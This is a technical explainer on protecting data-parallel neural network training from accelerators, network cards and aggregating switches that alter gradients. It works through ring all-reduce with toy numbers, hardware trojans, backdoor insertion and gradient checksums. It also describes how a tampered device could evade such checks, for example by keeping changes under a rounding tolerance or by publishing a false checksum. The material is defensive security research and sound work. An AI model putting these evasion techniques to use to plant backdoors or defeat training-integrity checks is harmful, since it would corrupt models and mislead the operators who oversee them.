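# Protecting data-parallel training against accelerators, network cards and switches that alter gradients

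## How gradients are combined, and where hardware can change them

Data-parallel training trains one neural network on many machines at once. Each machine holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. After every step, the machines exchange their results over a network, add them up, and apply the same change to every copy. The method relies on every chip computing its share correctly and on the network returning the true sum. Because the sum goes into every copy, an error in one defective or deliberately altered device can change the whole model.

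Several kinds of device handle the gradients as they are summed. Accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic of training. Network cards move data between machines. Switches connect the machines, and in some clusters they also add the gradients together.

### One training step

Training a neural network adjusts its many parameters, or weights, in small steps. In each step, an accelerator runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error of the outputs, and works backwards to compute a gradient. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, giving how a small change in that parameter would affect the error on the batch. If an entry is positive, raising the parameter would raise the error, so the training software lowers the parameter slightly.

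A worker is a participant that contributes one gradient to the sum. In a small cluster it may be a single accelerator. In a large one it is usually a replica, meaning one full copy of the model together with all the accelerators that hold it. For n workers, Sapio, Canini and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation*, write the training step as

x(t+1) = x(t) + Δ(x(t), D₁) + … + Δ(x(t), Dₙ)

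where x(t) is the vector of parameters at step t, Dᵢ is the batch that worker i uses in that step, and Δ is the worker's proposed update, normally a multiple of its gradient.

A toy model with three parameters and four workers makes this concrete. Suppose the workers compute these gradients:

- Worker 1: (2, −1, 3)
- Worker 2: (0, 4, 1)
- Worker 3: (1, 1, −2)
- Worker 4: (−3, 0, 2)

The sum is (0, 4, 4) and the average is (0, 1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, every copy leaves its first parameter unchanged and lowers the other two by 0.1. The four gradients differ considerably even though all are correct, because each comes from different data. This normal variation makes a false gradient harder to detect.

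Real gradients have one entry for each model parameter. Sapio and colleagues put typical updates at hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, and those of the largest models of their day at more than 32 gigabytes. Training stalls until the devices finish exchanging gradients, so engineers have worked hard to add them quickly. Their designs determine which numbers each device handles.

### Ring all-reduce

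Workers add their gradients together using an operation called all-reduce. *NEURON-Fabric* (Wang, Huang and Lung, 2026) defines it as an operation in which every participant contributes a vector, the system sums or averages the vectors, and every participant receives the result. In the obvious implementation, each worker sends its whole gradient to all the others. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes this as simple but inefficient, because four workers would send twelve full gradients over the network at every step.

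Ring all-reduce needs half that traffic with four workers. The workers form a logical ring in which each sends only to its successor, so 1 sends to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 back to 1. Each worker splits its gradient into as many segments as there are workers. The total traffic for n workers is 2(n−1) gradients, or six for four workers. According to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), the ring is the default all-reduce method for data-parallel training in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs.

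Ring all-reduce has two phases. In the first, reduce-scatter, each worker receives a partial sum for one segment from its predecessor in the ring, adds its own numbers for that segment, and passes the result on. In the toy model, the first three segments hold one number each and the fourth is empty, because the gradients have only three entries.

| Reduce-scatter | First number | Second number | Third number |
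|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Worker 1 sends 2 | Worker 2 sends 4 | Worker 3 sends −2 |
| After one hop | Worker 2: 2 + 0 = 2 | Worker 3: 4 + 1 = 5 | Worker 4: −2 + 2 = 0 |
| After two hops | Worker 3: 2 + 1 = 3 | Worker 4: 5 + 0 = 5 | Worker 1: 0 + 3 = 3 |
| After three hops | Worker 4: 3 − 3 = **0** | Worker 1: 5 − 1 = **4** | Worker 2: 3 + 1 = **4** |

At this point each finished number exists on only one worker. In the all-gather phase, the workers pass the finished numbers around the ring again, this time without adding anything. For example, worker 2 sends the finished third number to worker 3, which stores it and forwards it to worker 4, which stores it and forwards it to worker 1. After these three hops, all four workers hold (0, 4, 4).

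*Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the same sequence through the library's code, where one pass over k GPUs takes 2k−1 steps, or seven for four GPUs. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (2026) notes that a worker can begin the all-gather phase as soon as it has received its last chunk of the first phase, so the workers do not all change phase on a common signal.

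### Adding in a server or in a switch

In an older arrangement, workers send their gradients to dedicated machines called parameter servers, which add the gradients, update the parameters and send the new values back. Operators divide the model among several servers to keep any one from becoming a bottleneck.

With in-network aggregation, the workers stream their gradients to a switch, which sums them as they arrive and returns only the total. Each worker sends one gradient's worth of data and receives the same amount, for a total of two. In a ring of n workers, each worker's total is 4(n−1)/n, which is three for four workers and close to four for many. Sapio and colleagues built such a system, SwitchML, on a programmable switch, and the technique is also sold commercially. Hu and colleagues describe NCCL algorithms that hand the reduction to switches through NVIDIA's SHARP technology, and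 others that use the NVSwitch chips connecting GPUs inside a single server. NVIDIA's *Networking Reliability and Observability at Scale with NCCL 2.24* lists all-reduce among the operations for which that release improved SHARP support. A defender checking a cluster for switches that do arithmetic should therefore look inside the servers as well as between them.

These designs distribute trust differently. In a ring, every accelerator does a share of the adding, and no single device receives all four original gradients. A parameter server or an aggregating switch has access to every gradient that reaches it and alone determines what the workers get back.

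### Three positions for a tampered part

Suppose someone wants the third number in the gradient sum to be 9 when it should be 4. An accelerator, a network card or an aggregating switch can each make this change, and each leaves different evidence.

In the first case, the accelerator in worker 3 contributes (1, 1, 3) instead of the correct gradient, (1, 1, −2). The ring adds what it receives without error, so all four workers end up with the same wrong sum, (0, 4, 9). Checking the addition or comparing the four copies would not reveal the problem. Someone has to recompute the gradient for worker 3's batch on a trustworthy device. Comparing worker 3 with its peers would not help here, because the correct third entries are 3, 1, −2 and 2. The false value, 3, is within the range of the other workers' entries, while the true value, −2, is not.

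In a ring, an accelerator also adds its gradient to the partial sum it receives from other workers, so it can falsify that sum even when its own gradient is correct. For the third number, worker 1 receives 0 and should add its own 3 and pass on 3. If it passes on 8 instead, worker 2 adds its 1 and the final sum is again 9. This time the addition itself is wrong, so a check on the sum could detect the error.

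A network card carries the traffic between its machine and the others, and the effect of tampering there depends on timing. If worker 3's card changes the outgoing −2 to 3 at the start of reduce-scatter, the later workers build their partial sums on the false value (5, then 8, then 9) and all four copies receive (0, 4, 9). If the card instead changes the finished sum from 4 to 9 on its way to worker 4 during all-gather, workers 2 and 3 keep the correct sum while workers 4 and 1 store the wrong one. Workers 2 and 3 then lower their third parameter by 0.1, and workers 4 and 1 lower theirs by 0.225. The copies are different models from that step on, and ordinary data-parallel training does nothing to make them identical again. With an aggregating switch, changing a number that a machine sends affects every machine, while changing a result that a machine receives affects only that machine.

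Hu and colleagues report that a network card reads and writes GPU memory directly when the two share a suitable connection. The data then bypasses the host processor and its memory, so security software on the host cannot see it as it passes. They also report that the library splits each operation into parallel channels, which can go through different network cards on a machine that has several. One bad card among eight may therefore handle only part of the gradient.

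An aggregating switch can receive four correct gradients, compute their sum as (0, 4, 4), and return (0, 4, 9) to every worker. The copies still agree, as they did with the bad accelerator, but the returned total doesn't match the gradients the workers sent. Together, the workers have enough information to detect this. A parameter server can alter the total in the same way. A switch that only forwards packets doesn't compute a sum, so it can't falsify one. It is in a similar position to a network card, except that it may carry the traffic of many machines.

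To change chosen parameters precisely, someone who tampers with the network also has to work out which gradient values correspond to those parameters. Wang and colleagues explain that the widely used PyTorch software packs gradients into buckets for speed, and one bucket may mix entries from quite different parts of the model. A network card or switch receives a stream of chunks without layer names. An attacker can still do random damage, but a precise change requires information from elsewhere, such as a copy of the training code.

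### Accidents and deliberate changes

Hardware can also produce wrong results by accident without raising an error signal, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). One possible cause is a worn or badly made arithmetic unit. Operators of large clusters have to plan for SDC even if they aren't worried about attackers.

The size of an accidental error depends on which bit or circuit fails. For example, flipping one bit of the final result 4 (0100 in binary) gives 5, 6, 0 or 12. A defective unit may repeat its error whenever it receives the same inputs, but the error is unrelated to what the model is learning and does not stop when a check begins.

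A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that alters its behaviour, often only under chosen conditions. Its designer can choose when it alters a gradient, by how much and in which direction. A designer who also knows the defences can keep these alterations below an alarm threshold or make the trojan inactive during diagnostic tests. A method that finds most accidental faults may therefore find few trojans, and success rates measured on silent data corruption (SDC) do not apply to trojans.

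Deliberate tampering can also be present in many devices at once. Comparing two machines works well against SDC because two independent accidents rarely produce the same wrong number. But a change to a shared chip design reaches every chip made from it, so two such chips can produce the same wrong number.

The nearest public precedent involves ordinary software. SentinelLABS's *fast16*, published in 2026, describes malware whose core components date from 2005. The malware altered high-precision calculation programs in memory so that they produced small, systematic errors. The best matches for its targets were engineering and simulation packages, including one used for crash testing. Checking a result on a second computer could have exposed the sabotage, but the malware also spread across the local network, so the second computer was more likely to give the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS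 could not identify all the target programs, and the purpose of the errors remains uncertain. The technique is clear, though, and it works against comparing results between computers, which defenders of a training run are likely to try first.

### What an attacker might want

An attacker's crudest aim is to stop training. A switch that returns nothing halts every worker, because they all wait for the sum. A single gradient entry set to "not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result, makes the corresponding entry of the sum undefined for every copy of the model. Such sabotage wastes time and money, but the operator notices at once and can go back to a saved copy of the model.

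Degrading the model is harder to notice. Wrong gradients can slow learning or leave the finished model somewhat worse, and an operator may well blame the data or the settings. One reported case of interference with training did not involve hardware. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) adds that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages over alleged changes to code in June and July of that year, and that by its account official projects were unaffected. These are one party's allegations, but they suggest that sabotage by insiders can go on for weeks.

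The attacker's most demanding aim is targeted manipulation, which means planting a chosen behaviour in the model while the ordinary measures of training look normal. The usual example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the toy model, the attacker would want the false numbers to push the three parameters in a particular direction, step after step, with each push small. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, backdoor insertion and information theft among the things that trojans in accelerators could make possible, though information theft requires no change to a gradient.

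These aims call for different levels of protection. Crashes are obvious, and a large loss of quality shows up in testing. A backdoor is not obvious and does not show up in testing, so it requires the strongest defence.

### What researchers have shown in hardware

The idea of trojans aimed at neural networks goes back at least to Clements and Lao (2018). Their paper *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* reported that altering on average 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to make a digit classifier give a chosen answer to a chosen input. In the most complete demonstration, *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx Vitis AI processing unit, and ran it on a programmable chip.

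Their trojan works at inference, when a finished model is in use. An accelerator cannot hold a whole model at once, so parameters stream into it from external memory. The added circuit replaces a few parameters with stored values as they arrive from chosen memory addresses. It does nothing until someone loads those values, which can happen long after the chip has left the factory, and it stays inactive for every model except the target. The copy of the model in memory never changes, so it passes integrity checks.

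The attack targeted a traffic-sign classifier. Replacing 30 parameters, 0.069% of the total, made the model read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign in about 78% of cases when a trigger patch covered 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on normal images stayed at around 94%, the same as before the attack but after the model's conversion to the chip's number format. The circuit grew by 0.24% and took no extra time to run. Replacing up to 100 parameters raised the success rate only to 83%.

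These results show that a very small circuit can make a precise, conditional change that software outside the chip does not detect, but they don't show that the same technique works on gradients. Warnecke and colleagues studied a finished model and computed the replacement values in advance. During training, the parameters change at every step and each batch gives a new gradient, so a fixed list of replacements would soon be out of date. One of their experiments weakens this objection, because the backdoors still worked in roughly 79% to 92% of cases after 20 further rounds of training on a finished model. However, a full training run moves the parameters much further than that.

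Their advice on detection also applies to training. They think that inspecting the chip itself, layer by layer under an electron microscope, is not feasible in practice, and if the designer or a supplier inserted the trojan, there is no clean chip for comparison. Comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same model running in software could reveal a discrepancy.

Other work has attacked models through memory faults. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. They produced up to eight bit flips and cut the accuracy of models by as much as 80%. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes such earlier GPU attacks as untargeted. Its own attack takes over the tables that govern GPU memory and can then alter the model's program code, which degrades the model more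 stealthily. Neither attack targets gradients, but an intruder with the access gained in the second no longer depends on lucky bit flips.

Industry has begun to treat this as a practical problem. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, presents a demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a security company that sells protection against such compromises. It shows how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning undetected by traditional security controls. Press coverage described the possible effects as changed model weights (Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*) and dangerous answers to users' questions (Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*). A month later, Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, listed GPU memory exploits, ways to bypass server firmware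 protection, and counterfeit chips among the reasons AI security must extend beyond software.

The evidence on altered training comes from related attacks. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor by injecting faults while a network was learning, though the faults changed intermediate values inside the network and the task was recognising handwritten digits. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious software module in the training system can plant a backdoor by altering gradients.

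Searches of research papers and news up to early December 2026 found no public case of a hardware implant altering gradients during training, either in an attack or in a laboratory demonstration. The lack of a laboratory demonstration suggests that the attack is difficult or that few people have tried it. The lack of a known attack is weaker evidence of either, because the victim of a successful implant would have little reason to look for it. Similarly, one of the main files of the fast16 malware sat in VirusTotal, a public malware collection, for nearly ten years, and almost none of the scanners there flagged it.

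## Checking that all-reduce returned the correct sum

In the four-worker example, a tampered switch received four correct gradients and returned (0, 4, 9) instead of (0, 4, 4). The workers could detect this by sending each other their full gradients and redoing the addition, but that would take more traffic than the all-reduce itself. A gradient checksum, a short number computed from a gradient, lets the workers run nearly the same test while sending only one number each.

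### Why protected links are not enough

Networks already use error-detecting codes. The sender attaches a short code computed from the packet, and the receiver recomputes it and discards the packet if the two differ. Sapio and colleagues suggest a simple checksum like this for SwitchML, their aggregating switch. It detects bits that flip on a cable but not changes made by a tampered device, which can attach the right code for the new value.

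A message authentication code (MAC) also depends on a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold, so a device without the key cannot produce a valid code for an altered packet. However, a MAC does not protect against changes made by a device that holds the key. In a ring, each worker reads a partial sum, adds its own numbers and sends the result under a new code. If worker 1 sends 8 when it should send 3, worker 2 still receives a packet with a valid code. If the network card does the encryption, it also holds the key and can change numbers before encrypting them.

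An aggregating switch has to add the numbers it receives, which ordinary encryption prevents. Sapio and colleagues leave encrypted traffic out of scope and suggest not using encryption. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) stated that there was no secure way to have the network perform all-reduce, and that the best existing systems sent the network unprotected data. It proposes homomorphic encryption, which lets a device add encrypted numbers that it cannot read.

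Encryption of this kind hides the gradients but does not by itself stop the switch from changing their sum. In a simple version, the workers add secret masks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 to their third entries, which are 3, 1, −2 and 2. The switch receives 13, 21, 28 and 42 and returns 104, and the workers subtract 100 to get 4. If the switch adds 5 and returns 109, the workers get 9, even though the switch never knew the true sum. *TimeCrypt* (2018), which describes a system for processing encrypted data streams, calls such schemes malleable by design.

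An ordinary MAC can't fix this, because no worker ever sent the total and so no worker could have attached a code to it. As *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) explains, the device in the middle needs a homomorphic MAC, whose codes for the inputs combine into a valid code for the output. TimeCrypt computes the code for an encrypted number c as

σ = (s − c)/Z mod p

where p is a prime, Z is a secret, and s is a secret number. Adding up the codes gives (Σs − Σc)/Z, so anyone who knows Z and Σs can test whether Z·Σσ + Σc equals Σs. A switch that shifts the sum by d must also shift the total of the codes by −d/Z, and without Z it can only guess. But every gradient entry needs its own code, which roughly doubles the traffic. The workers must also keep Z secret, and a single tampered accelerator could leak it to a tampered switch.

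### A checksum that survives addition

A gradient checksum relies on the same property of addition but needs far less data. All workers use one list of multipliers, r, with a multiplier for each gradient entry. Worker i multiplies each entry of its gradient gᵢ by the matching multiplier and adds up the products to get r·gᵢ. Since multiplication distributes over addition,

r·g₁ + r·g₂ + … + r·gₙ = r·(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) = r·G

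where G is the correct sum. Each worker publishes its r·gᵢ, and everyone compares the total with r times the sum that all-reduce returned. The idea is an old one: according to *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), Huang and Abraham introduced checksums for matrix operations in 1984.

If every multiplier is one, the checksum is the sum of the entries. This is too weak, because an attacker can raise one entry and lower another by the same amount without changing the sum.

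| | Entries | Checksum with r = (1, 1, 1) | Checksum with r = (3, 7, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | (2, −1, 3) | 4 | 5 |
| Worker 2 | (0, 4, 1) | 5 | 30 |
| Worker 3 | (1, 1, −2) | 0 | 6 |
| Worker 4 | (−3, 0, 2) | −1 | −5 |
| Total of the four checksums | | 8 | 36 |
| Correct sum | (0, 4, 4) | 8 | 36 |
| Altered sum | (1, 3, 4) | 8 | 32 |

The altered sum passes the all-ones check but fails the check with r = (3, 7, 2). But an attacker who knows r can return (2, 4, 1), which also gives 36. Any fixed, public r has this weakness, so the workers need to choose r at random and keep it secret until the attacker has committed to a sum.

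When the entries are whole numbers, the workers can pick a prime p, draw each multiplier at random from 0 to p − 1, and keep only the remainder of each checksum after division by p. Let e be the difference between the returned sum and the correct one. The check misses the error only if r·e is a multiple of p. Suppose entry k of e is not a multiple of p. Whatever the other multipliers are, exactly one of the p possible values of rₖ makes r·e a multiple of p, so the chance of a miss is 1/p. For the altered sum (1, 3, 4), e is (1, −1, 0), and the check misses the error only when r₁ equals r₂.

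With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of missing an error is about 4 in 10¹⁹, or 4 in 10¹³ over a million steps of training. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the error, so the check is as likely to catch a change of 1 in one entry as a change of a million in every entry. This makes the exact form of the check valuable against small, targeted changes.

The check also adds little computation or network traffic. The workers can generate r from a short shared seed, so they don't have to send a billion multipliers. Each worker then does two multiplications per parameter, one for its own gradient and one for the returned sum. Training takes several multiplications per parameter for each token of text, and a step processes many tokens. In experiments on general data processing, *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) measured an overhead below 5% for checking distributed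 sums with near-certainty.

### When the check can be trusted

The attacker must not learn r until the sum is fixed. If worker 1's accelerator has r in advance, it can add (2, 0, −3) to a partial sum and still publish the correct checksum for its own gradient. The totals will match, and anyone who later recomputes worker 1's gradient will find nothing wrong. The workers should reveal r only after all of them have received the sum. If they reveal it earlier, a tampered switch can alter the copies it has not yet sent so that they pass the check.

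No single worker should choose r. Each worker can pick a random number and publish a cryptographic hash of it before the all-reduce. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice no one can find different data with the same hash. After the all-reduce, the workers reveal their numbers and combine them into the seed for r. They need a new seed at every step.

Each worker should also publish a hash of its gradient before anyone reveals r. If the check fails, the operator must find out whether something altered the sum or a worker published a false checksum. The workers can then reveal their gradients, and the hashes prevent a tampered worker from substituting a different one. BTARD, a protocol for training among participants who do not trust each other, uses hashes in this way.

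The checksums must also reach the other workers unaltered, because a switch that can change both the sum and the checksums can make them match. No network device has to add the checksums together, so the workers can send them to each other with ordinary message authentication codes (MACs), even through the suspect switch. The switch can then block the checksums but cannot change them undetected. If the suspect network card holds the MAC keys, it can forge the MACs, so the checksums should go through a different card or the host processor should compute the MACs.

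Finally, every worker has to check its own copy of the sum. If worker 3's card changes the finished third entry from 4 to 9 on its way to worker 4, workers 2 and 3 still hold the correct sum and their checks pass, but the checks on workers 4 and 1 give 46 instead of 36. A card with direct access to GPU memory might also change the sum after the check, so the software should block the card's access to that memory before checking.

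### Rounding

The 1/p result requires exact arithmetic, but accelerators normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation. The sum therefore depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 gives 1000 from left to right, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) say in *OPEN-1B* that this is why two people who follow the same training recipe end up with slightly different models.

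Even when nothing is wrong, the two sides of the check disagree slightly, so the defender has to set a tolerance. *Calibrating the Checksum*, which deals with matrix multiplication, reports that the literature divides over how to choose it. The problem is worse with BF16, a 16-bit format common in training that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that the rounding error from storing output in BF16 overwhelms a checksum computed over that output.

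Suppose the sum has 10⁹ entries, each with an independent rounding error of 0.1% of a typical entry, and the multipliers in r are random signs, +1 or −1. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number. The noise in the checksum is therefore about √10⁹ × 0.001, or 32 times the size of a typical entry. An attacker could change one entry by ten times its normal size without being detected.

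The simplest remedy is to divide the gradient into blocks and compute a checksum for each. With 10,000 entries per block, the noise falls to √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1 times the size of a typical entry. Each worker now publishes 100,000 four-byte checksums, which total 400 kilobytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for the gradient in BF16.

More blocks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the noise follows a bell curve, a tolerance of seven times its usual size produces about one false alarm in four million steps. The attacker can then change a single entry undetected by at most 0.7 of the entry's typical size. Random signs also make two equal changes cancel half the time, so a single check can miss them. Repeating the check with 20 independent sets of signs reduces the chance of missing a large pair of equal changes to about one in a million.

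An attacker can also make a small change to every entry. If each entry moves by 0.1% of its typical size, no block stands out from the rounding noise. But the 100,000 differences together would spread about 40% more widely than usual, which a defender who had measured the normal spread could notice. Changes a tenth as large would widen the spread by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation between steps would probably hide.

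These figures are optimistic because real rounding errors are not fully independent and can grow as a partial sum passes through more workers. Theoretical analysis of rounding error can help set the tolerance. *TTrace* (2025) uses it to derive thresholds for a tool that finds software bugs in distributed training. The tool found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training library. But unlike a bug, an attacker who knows the threshold can deliberately keep the errors they introduce below it.

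### Making the sum exact

Using whole numbers removes the need for a tolerance. SwitchML already does this, because programmable switches can't add ordinary floating-point numbers. For each block of entries, the workers multiply their gradients by

f = (2³¹ − 1)/(n·2ᵐ)

and round to the nearest integer. Here 2ᵐ is the largest absolute value in the block on any worker, rounded up to a power of two. In the toy example the largest value is 4 and there are four workers, so f is about 134 million. Worker 3's entry of −2 becomes roughly −268 million. Even if all four workers sent a 4, the total would just fit into a 32-bit integer. The workers divide the result by f at the end.

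Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so the workers can use the exact check, which has a 1/p chance of missing an error. Converting the gradients to integers still rounds each entry, but this happens before each worker computes its checksum, so both sides of the check use the same rounded values.

The check has one gap, which is that it does not verify m. To agree on m, each worker sends its largest exponent for the next block along with the current block, and the switch returns the maximum. A tampered switch could return a value that is far too high. The workers would then scale their gradients down too much, and small entries would round to zero. The check would still pass because the switch would have added the scaled values correctly. To prevent this, the workers can publish their own maxima with their checksums.

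Sapio and colleagues found little loss of accuracy from the conversion. An image classifier trained on eight workers for 64,000 steps reached 91–93%, similar to ordinary training. That is weak evidence about today's large language models, which are far bigger. The conversion also increases traffic, because a 32-bit integer takes twice the space of a BF16 number. Sapio and colleagues tried a 16-bit floating-point format too, but their switch could support only half the format's range, and they expected this to harm training.

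Another way to get an exact comparison is to keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of addition. Anyone who has the gradients can then repeat the additions and get the same bits. Donaghy and colleagues did this when they trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on six machines with eight GPUs each. For four machines, their method first adds the gradients in pairs and then adds the two results, so every machine computes (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). The machines send the whole gradient at each stage, where a ring would send a fraction of it. Numbers of machines that are not powers of two require further stages. Donaghy and colleagues timed the method on 804 megabytes of data against NCCL's ring all-reduce:

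| Machines | Fixed order | NCCL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 548 ms | 485 ms | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1,218 ms | 767 ms | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2,824 ms | 798 ms | 3.54 |

The network was slow by the standards of large clusters, so the ratios may differ elsewhere. Donaghy and colleagues also recorded a hash of the training state at every step so that outsiders could check the run. Hashing lengthened each step from roughly 22 to 28 seconds, though they expect to remove most of the added time by computing the hash on the GPU.

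Repeating all the additions requires every worker's full gradient, so a defender would more likely check a random sample of blocks, chosen after the sum is fixed. Checking 1% of blocks at each step has only a 1% chance of catching a single change to one block. If the attacker alters one block at every step, the chance of catching at least one change within 300 steps is 95%.

Using integers with the exact checksum is the strongest of these options for a cluster that can handle the extra traffic, because it covers every entry at every step. Block checksums are the easiest to add to an existing system, but they can miss changes about the size of the rounding error.

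### Switches that add incorrectly by design

Even an untampered switch can return a wrong sum. In *Argo*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) used model checking, in which a program explores every possible order of events in a system, to find ten bugs in five systems that compute in switches. Two were in ATP, which adds gradients for several training jobs that share a switch. ATP tracks the progress of an addition in an 8-bit field. When Song and colleagues set the field to 40, above its intended limit of 32, the switch absorbed all 40 packets from a worker and never returned a result. In another test, lost packets caused the switch's count of completed additions to differ from the number the workers had requested.

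Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriNC*, examined nine systems and found violations in seven, including SwitchML, ATP and a third gradient-adding system, NetReduce. The SwitchML defect produces a wrong sum. The switch has limited memory, so it adds the gradient in chunks and reuses each memory slot. If S chunks are in progress at once, chunk t and chunk t + 2S share a slot. The failure takes four steps:

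1. A worker sends chunk t. The reply is late, so the worker sends the chunk again.
2. The late reply arrives, and the worker moves on to chunk t + S.
3. The network delivers the second copy of chunk t only after the switch has finished chunk t + S.
4. The switch adds this old copy to chunk t + 2S.

With S = 100, numbers meant for chunk 7 are added to the sum for chunk 207, which belongs to a different part of the model. VeriNC found this sequence of events in three seconds, and Bai and colleagues reproduced it in the real SwitchML code by delaying selected packets. Storing a sequence number with each slot would prevent the error. In ATP, a late packet can occupy a slot permanently, and in NetReduce, a lost packet can make a worker resend the same data forever. All three systems work correctly if the network neither loses nor reorders packets.

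The SwitchML defect matters for security because an attacker can exploit it without changing any data. A tampered network card or an ordinary forwarding switch only has to hold back one packet, and every packet would still pass its MAC check. The gradient checksum would catch the error, because the returned sum for chunk 207 would not match the gradients. The other failures stall training, so the operator would notice them anyway.

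Model checking can find such mistakes before anyone builds the system. The designers of EPIC, a newer protocol for in-network communication, used VeriNC to find and fix a flaw in how it managed its buffers. But Bai and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers the model the user wrote, not the finished implementation. It would not cover a trojan in the switch chip.

### What training systems check today

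Searches up to early December 2026 found no collective library that tests the returned sum against the workers' gradients. Operators do run related checks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on training two language models, describes hash checks as important for preventing failures in large runs. The checks mainly caught silent data corruption from defective GPUs. In one run, one machine with faulty arithmetic raised the gradient's overall size to about a million. The checks also caught replicas that had diverged and bugs in collective communication.

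Ordinary hashes are useful for checking values that should be identical on every machine. No one can compute the hash of a sum from the hashes of the gradients, so comparing hashes of the returned sum shows only that all workers received the same numbers. The hashes would still agree if an aggregating switch returned the same wrong sum, such as (0, 4, 9), to every worker.

The same limit applies to PAFT, the method proposed in *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training*. PAFT periodically synchronizes the model parameters by copying them between workers, more often when they have drifted further apart. It helped training recover from many aggregation errors in tests that included GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. But it responds to differences between workers, so it can't correct the error when every worker receives the same wrong sum.

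The closest working example of a check on the addition itself comes from federated learning, in which separate organisations or devices train a model together without sharing their data. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025), three servers under separate control add the participants' gradients and use MACs to detect a server that deviates from the protocol. This protection increased traffic between the servers about 2.67 times and their running time up to 3.67 times. Much of the system's work goes into hiding the gradients from the servers, which an operator training on its own cluster may not need.

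### A false gradient, correctly added

A gradient checksum tests only the addition, not the gradients being added. Suppose worker 3's accelerator contributes (1, 1, 3) instead of the correct (1, 1, −2). With r = (3, 7, 2), this gradient's checksum is 16 and the four workers' checksums total 46. The returned sum, (0, 4, 9), also has a checksum of 46, so the check passes.

An accelerator that falsifies a partial sum in the ring can escape detection in the same way. If worker 1 adds 8 to the third entry instead of its own 3, publishing the correct checksum for its gradient, 5, would expose the change. But a tampered accelerator can publish 15, the checksum for (2, −1, 8), and the totals will again match at 46. This commits it to a false gradient, so anyone who recomputes worker 1's gradient from the same batch can show that 15 is wrong.

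## Comparing model copies and training statistics across replicas

The gradient checksum tests the returned sum before the workers use it. A consistency check runs after the update and compares values that should be identical on every replica, most importantly the weights. Operators can also compare values that should only be similar, such as each replica's error on its training data or the size of its gradient. Both comparisons add little overhead, but neither repeats the gradient computation.

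### Hashing the weights

Data-parallel workers start from identical weights and apply the same update at every step, so training software normally has no reason to re-send the weights. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Weights dont sychronise in multi GPU training*, a user printed a checksum of the weights on every worker and found that the checksums differed. Someone replied that re-sending the weights would be wasteful and suggested a software cause for the mismatch, since PyTorch may skip the exchange of gradients if a program runs part of the model outside the usual function. A mismatch is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove that the hardware is faulty.

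Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe how the AI company Adept came to compare weights during training. A large run had suddenly produced an undefined value. They repeated it in a deterministic mode, where runs should match exactly, and the undefined value appeared at a different step each time. Then one run produced a slightly different loss instead, with no other sign of trouble. (The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.) To find the cause, they ran the same job separately on every machine, and one machine gave a different result within 1,000 seconds. The check they added to training works roughly as follows:

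1. Every N steps, each replica finishes its update and waits before starting the next batch.
2. Each replica computes a hash of its weights and its optimizer state.
3. The replicas exchange the hashes, which are only a few bytes each.
4. If the hashes agree, training continues. If they differ, the operator stops the run, keeps the differing copies for investigation, and returns to a saved copy of the model from before the error.

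The optimizer state is the data that the update rule carries from one step to the next. AdamW, a common rule, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Hashing these averages makes a change harder to cover up. For example, a network card could add 5 to one entry of the sum and subtract 5 at the next step. The weights would then match again under the toy model's simple update rule, but the averages of the squares would still differ. The hash should also cover the 32-bit weights that the optimizer updates, because a small difference can disappear when they are rounded to the 16-bit copies used for most of the arithmetic.

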